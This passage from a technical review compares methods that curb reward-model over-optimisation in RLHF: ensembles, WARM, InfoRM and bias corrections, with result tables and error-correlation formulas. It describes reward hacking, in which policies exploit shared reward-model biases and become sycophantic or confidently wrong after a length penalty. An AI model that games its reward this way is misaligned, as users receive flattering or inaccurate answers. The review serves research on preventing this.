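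Ramé and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in their reinforcement learning test, but they used smaller reward models, one summarisation task and an ensemble of only two members. The closest match in the later work is the 2024 summarisation test, where WARM did slightly better against InfoRM than the ensemble did. All of these results could be correct if the ranking depends on the task and on how many models each method combines.

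### An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty

The least favourable results for InfoRM came from a much simpler rival. Miao and colleagues also trained policies on a standard reward model with a KL penalty, choosing the coefficient from eight values between 0.0001 and 1. InfoRM, without any penalty, had these wins and losses against it:

| Base model | Helpfulness | AlpacaFarm | Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF |
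|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 64.4 / 9.9 | 45.2 / 19.9 | 34.9 / 28.4 | 39.6 / 24.6 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 63.1 / 12.1 | 56.4 / 10.6 | 25.1 / 27.3 | 24.0 / 27.1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 70.5 / 9.1 | 61.5 / 13.4 | 37.6 / 32.9 | 39.6 / 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 62.1 / 14.7 | 44.8 / 19.5 | 29.7 / 37.8 | 31.5 / 35.5 |

InfoRM won easily on helpfulness and AlpacaFarm. On the two sets of safety prompts, it lost narrowly with Llama 3 and more clearly with Qwen2.5, by 37.8% to 29.7% on harmlessness. The paper nevertheless describes InfoRM as consistently better than existing approaches to reward modelling. It did consistently beat the other reward models without a penalty, but not this baseline.

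In the same results, InfoRM's lead over WARM and every ensemble was larger than its lead over the standard reward model with a KL penalty, on both sets of safety prompts and with all four base models. This suggests that one reward model with a well-chosen penalty did better on these prompts than several reward models without a penalty.

The result tables list a KL penalty only for the standard reward model and InfoRM, so WARM and the ensembles appear to have run without one. Both methods had worked well with a small penalty in their developers' tests. The 2025 comparison is fair in that InfoRM had no penalty either, but it probably understates how well an ensemble or WARM could perform in practice.

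InfoRM also improves with a suitable penalty. When Miao and colleagues added the IBL penalty to InfoRM, it beat the standard reward model with a KL penalty on harmlessness prompts for all four base models. The margin was narrowest with Qwen2.5, at 33.9% to 27.1%.

### Ensembles and WARM as baselines elsewhere

Fu and Xue tested the merged reward model UMM-RM using a KL coefficient of 0.01 for every method, a value they took from Coste and colleagues. In their GPT-4.1 nano comparisons, which covered the ensembles but not WARM, the mean was the hardest ensemble rule to beat, as it had been with Mistral and Qwen2.5. The six-expert version of UMM-RM had its smallest lead over the mean, while the four-expert version trailed the mean but led UWO by 6.9 points and WCO by 17.4.

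Ono and colleagues asked a different question of ensembles: can several small reward models do better than one larger one? They used three members and made each smaller than the single reward model, to keep total capacity similar. They trained the policies with Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. A gold model then compared the results with human-written reference responses. The table shows how often each policy's response won:

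| Task and policy | SFT model | Single reward model | UWO ensemble | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
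| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model in all four settings. With Pythia 1B, the policy was even worse than the SFT model. Using larger ensemble members did not improve that result, so small size cannot be the only problem.

On AlpacaFarm, the policy trained on the ensemble had about the same win rate as the SFT model, while the policy trained on the single reward model had a lower one. An ensemble can therefore prevent over-optimisation without improving the policy.

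Some of the gaps between methods are uncertain. The ensemble results for the two larger summarisation policies and for AlpacaFarm came from single runs, and the single reward model's win rate with Pythia 1B had a standard deviation of 5.4 points over three runs. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold-model win rate. This was fairly generous to the baselines, but it could inflate all the results because they used the same measure to compare the methods.

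### How the tests differ

The next table summarises the main conditions. "Not stated" refers to the number of models in the published descriptions of the experiments.

| Test | Judge | Ensemble | Models in weight average | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues, 2024 | A larger reward model, and the model that labelled the training data | 2 members, mean | 2 to 10 | Three KL penalties for WARM and a single reward model |
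| Miao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4 | UWO, size not stated | Not stated | Three learning rates for WARM |
| Miao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4 | Mean, WCO and UWO, size not stated | Not stated | Eight candidate KL penalties |
| Fu and Xue | Gold model for all methods, GPT-4.1 nano for ensembles | 4 members, all three rules | 3 | One KL penalty for every method |
| Ono and colleagues | An 8-billion-parameter gold model or GPT-4.1 nano | 3 smaller members, UWO | None tested | Each method tuned on the gold-model win rate |

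In all five tests, the researchers were promoting a method of their own, and that method did best overall. They didn't necessarily handicap the others, since people publish methods that work in their experiments, but none of these tests is an independent comparison of WARM, InfoRM and ensembles.

The judges could also have affected the margins. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the win rates GPT-4 produces as a judge depend on the wording of its prompt. A general preference for long answers is unlikely to explain InfoRM's lead over standard reward models, because the policies trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers. That preference could still affect comparisons with WARM and the ensembles if their policies wrote answers of a different length from InfoRM's.

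### Costs

Computing time is easier to compare than quality. Scoring with an ensemble took four times as long in Fu and Xue's test, but using smaller members can eliminate the extra time. In Ono and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 1B, a training step took about 7.5 seconds with either an ensemble of smaller models or the single reward model.

In the table, k is the number of ensemble members and M the number of models that WARM averages.

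| Method | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response | Uncertainty estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | One run | One reward-model pass, plus the SFT model for the penalty | None | Close to InfoRM on safety prompts, far behind on helpfulness |
| Ensemble | k runs, or less with shared parameters | k passes, or one with separate heads on a shared body | Disagreement between members | Tests by several groups, with mixed results in recent ones |
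| WARM | M runs | One pass | None after averaging | Ahead of a two-member ensemble in its developers' test, behind ensembles in the 2025 comparison |
| InfoRM | One run with a small extra layer | One pass | Distance from SFT responses, which is only an indirect sign of error | Ahead of WARM and ensembles in its developers' tests, mixed results in independent tests against other methods |

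## Errors that all three methods leave in place

Ensembles, WARM and InfoRM use preference data differently, but none of them adds evidence about whether the preferences are right. An error that every reward model learns from the data can therefore remain under all three methods. A short formula shows how much these shared errors limit the benefit of adding models to an ensemble.

### What several correlated models are worth

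Suppose J reward models score a response. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

σ² ( 1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J )

This comes from adding the J variances to the J(J − 1) covariances between models, each equal to ρσ², and dividing the total by J². Dividing σ² by the result gives the number of independent models that would do equally well:

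effective number = J / ( 1 + (J − 1)ρ )

| Models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.88 | 1.98 | 1.11 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 2 | 1.11 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models provide as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models provides more than 2 would. Survey statisticians use the same correction because four people from one household give a pollster less information than four strangers.

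### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab split each model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own. For J models, this gives:

- Variance of the mean score's error: Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- Average disagreement between models: Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging reduces only the individual part, which is also the only part that makes the scores differ.

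Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using the models' scores alone can reveal the error that all the models share. Suppose three reward models all give a response a score of 8. Its true quality could be 8, or 5 with every model overrating it by 3. The scores are identical in both cases, so a developer needs an outside measure of quality, or an assumption about the errors, to tell which is true.

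### How search magnifies the error

Afrin and Shihab also limit how far best-of-N sampling can inflate a score. If the ensemble picks the best of K candidates and v is the variance of the mean score's error, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

√( 2v log K )

plus any error that applies equally to every response to the prompt, which does not affect the ranking. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 points for one model, 2.08 for four and 1.86 for an unlimited number. Raising the number of candidates from 32 to 1,000 increases each limit by about 41%. The chosen response can also be worse than the best available candidate, by up to twice the limit on average.

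These limits assume that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. They also apply when earlier scores influence which candidates come next, but only if that assumption continues to hold as the search adapts. Afrin and Shihab say that it can fail while the policy itself is training, when over-optimisation is usually most severe.

### Measurements on real reward models

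Afrin and Shihab tested ensembles of reward models built on three families of language models, DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral. Four of these reward models were about as useful as 1.5 independent ones. With 32 candidate responses to choose from, using four reward models instead of one cut the inflation of the chosen response's score from 1.19 to 0.80 with one small policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another. The chosen response's shortfall from the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

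The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned reward model. Any noise in that model's scores appears as an error that all the tested models share. Suppose four models have independent errors with variance 1, and the reference model's noise also has variance 1. Their measured errors would have a correlation of 0.5, and the four models would appear to be equivalent to only 1.6 independent models.

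A second test avoided this problem by using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with answers that a program can check. A model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was correct on 44 of them. Afrin and Shihab then compared several ways of using five reward models to choose an answer:

| Selection rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
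|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Plain mean of five | 12 |
| Lowest of the five scores | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Mean weighted by the models' error covariances | 13 |

The last three rules each solved one more problem than the plain mean, far too small a difference to show that any of them is better. Using all five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

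The test covered one task and one weak policy, whose answers were right only about 3% of the time. It could easily miss a real difference between rules because there were so few correct answers to find. It also used best-of-N with at most 32 candidates, which optimises much less strongly than a long run of reinforcement learning.

### What weight averaging gives up

Averaging weights gives nearly the same scores as averaging outputs, so the formula applies approximately to WARM. WARM's reward models share their pretraining, initial scoring layer and preference data, which probably all raise the correlation between their errors. If that correlation were 0.8, six models would be equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, compared with 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5.

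The best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests lowered this correlation by combining separately pretrained models. WARM cannot do this because the models it averages must share their pretraining. But even very different models can make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Guneet Kohli (2026), which found that the votes of nine leading AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. By the formula, their average correlation was about 0.44.

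WARM also removes the signal from disagreement between reward models, but that signal cannot reveal errors the models share. To catch errors specific to one training run, a developer could keep the original models and compare their scores on occasional samples of the policy's responses.

Ramé and colleagues concede that WARM will probably keep any reliance on summary length that all its reward models share. They suggest that removing such a bias may require other methods, such as training the model to use features that remain predictive across data sources, or retraining only its last layer.

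### Biases that count as preferences

InfoRM is meant to remove only what Miao and colleagues call "preference-irrelevant" information, so it can keep a bias that reliably predicts the labels. More labels from the same people would only make that bias clearer in the data.

Clear instructions to the labeller may not prevent such a bias. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gemma judged responses under the constitution for Anthropic's model, Claude. That constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement with the user), but a reward model fitted to Gemma's preferences still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

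The researchers could see this because their reward model scores responses on a rubric of named behaviours, each with its own weight. They also trained a version that could not give undesirable behaviours a positive weight. InfoRM's latent dimensions are not named, so a developer cannot correct them this way. A rubric can also make it harder for the reward model to learn biases that depend on information outside the rubric.

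### When one bias replaces another

Developers who find a bias can penalise it directly, but optimisation may then exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a penalty on length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a strong open reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. They ran each setting four times, with these average results:

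| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance of stating more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the shift. The penalty did not affect accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered it a success.

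Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' tendency to favour confident answers. Shorter responses may also have given the model less room to work out an answer, which could lower accuracy even without a shift towards confidence.

Length may also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

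Reward models are usually tested on a fixed set of responses, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot rule out these failures. Their proof applies the same corrected reward model to four different starting policies. The test results are identical because the test responses do not come from the trained policies. After optimisation, however, one policy improves cleanly, another improves but picks up a new bias, and the other two get worse. Even knowing the true quality of every test response would not help, because the failures occur in responses outside the test set.

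They also found this gap with a published correction for length bias. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to many prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. With one of the corrected models, best-of-N accuracy on maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

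*One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect in this way. It proposes the narrower goal that length alone should not change the scores of equally correct answers. A reward model could then still give higher scores for detail that improves an answer.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without introducing another. Their experiments did not include WARM or InfoRM, which reduce many features at once instead of targeting one. But if either method removes weak spurious features and leaves a strong one such as length, optimisation may then exploit the strong one more.

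### New labels for the policy's own responses

The most direct remedy for distribution shift is to have people compare responses from the current policy and retrain the reward model on their choices. Ramé and colleagues note that this can make the reward model more reliable but requires continual labelling and computation. Even in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi's simulation, some over-optimisation remained after four rounds. New labels also repeat the old biases if the labellers judge in the same way, so correcting them may require experts, more time for each comparison or different instructions.

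Generating labels automatically is cheaper but may add little. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) tested an earlier method that retrains the reward model on synthetic labels for the policy's own responses. A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way to write summaries beat the reference summaries 57.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, but the results with synthetic labels varied widely between runs.

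### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues propose off-policy correction, which retrains the reward model on the original labels but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to produce. The weight for a pair is

( p(y⁺|x) / p₀(y⁺|x) ) × ( p(y⁻|x) / p₀(y⁻|x) )

where p is the current policy's probability of giving a response and p₀ is the SFT model's. If the current policy is three times as likely to give one response and twice as likely to give the other, the weight is 6.

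For long responses, these ratios can become so extreme that a few pairs dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in their main experiments. This turns a weight of one billion into about 1.02.

On the same summarisation task, two rounds of correction raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6% without any new labels. Such mild weights may not account for the whole gain, because the method also changes the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the SFT model. In a separate single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary PPO, 67.5% with only the KL penalty changed, and 71.7% with the full method. The new penalty alone produced about two-thirds of the improvement in that comparison.

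Off-policy correction addresses distribution shift but not biased labels. The full formula for the weight includes the probability that labellers prefer y⁺ to y⁻, but this probability is the same under both policies and cancels out. Any tendency of labellers to choose longer answers therefore remains in the reweighted data.

### Training data that separates cause from habit

Another approach changes the training data so that a spurious feature no longer predicts which response is preferred. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods of this kind. RRM adds examples that break the link between such features and the preference label, while CROME generates examples that change the qualities that should matter.

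Lu and colleagues instead add a signal that does not come from preference labels. They train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from a response. They expect a response that addresses the prompt to contain more information about it than padding or flattery does. Each of their 20,000 training prompts has four responses, three of them from different language models, so the decoder learns mainly from what the responses have in common.

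One approach to training the reward model gives a preference pair more influence if the preferred response also allows a better reconstruction of the prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.22% to 86.83%. Best-of-N selection also reportedly produced shorter answers with a higher length-adjusted win rate, which is more relevant to over-optimisation than accuracy on a fixed test.

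The decoder chose an original response over a stylistic rewrite 87.7% of the time, but it did little better than chance at identifying which of two responses people preferred. It can therefore counter some stylistic biases but cannot replace human judgement. It also tends to treat a refusal of a harmful request as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switch off its signal when it disagrees too strongly with the label.

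### Checks that do not depend on the reward model

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by optimising against it with best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run. They advise using at least two starting policies and measuring the responses' correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. This test can reveal a substitution among the measured features, but it may miss one involving an unmeasured feature.

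Afrin and Shihab developed a method that uses two outside measures of quality to set a guaranteed limit on how much an ensemble overrates the response it chooses. If the noise in the two measures is independent, it is no longer mistaken for an error shared by the ensemble. They tried the method on GSM8K, using exact checking as one measure and a separate reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was valid but useless, because it was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

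Open-ended tasks are harder still because they have no exact check. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models from different families and found that the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those prompts, responses that one model ranked highly tended to be ranked slightly lower by the other, so a developer could not safely treat either model as the true measure of quality.
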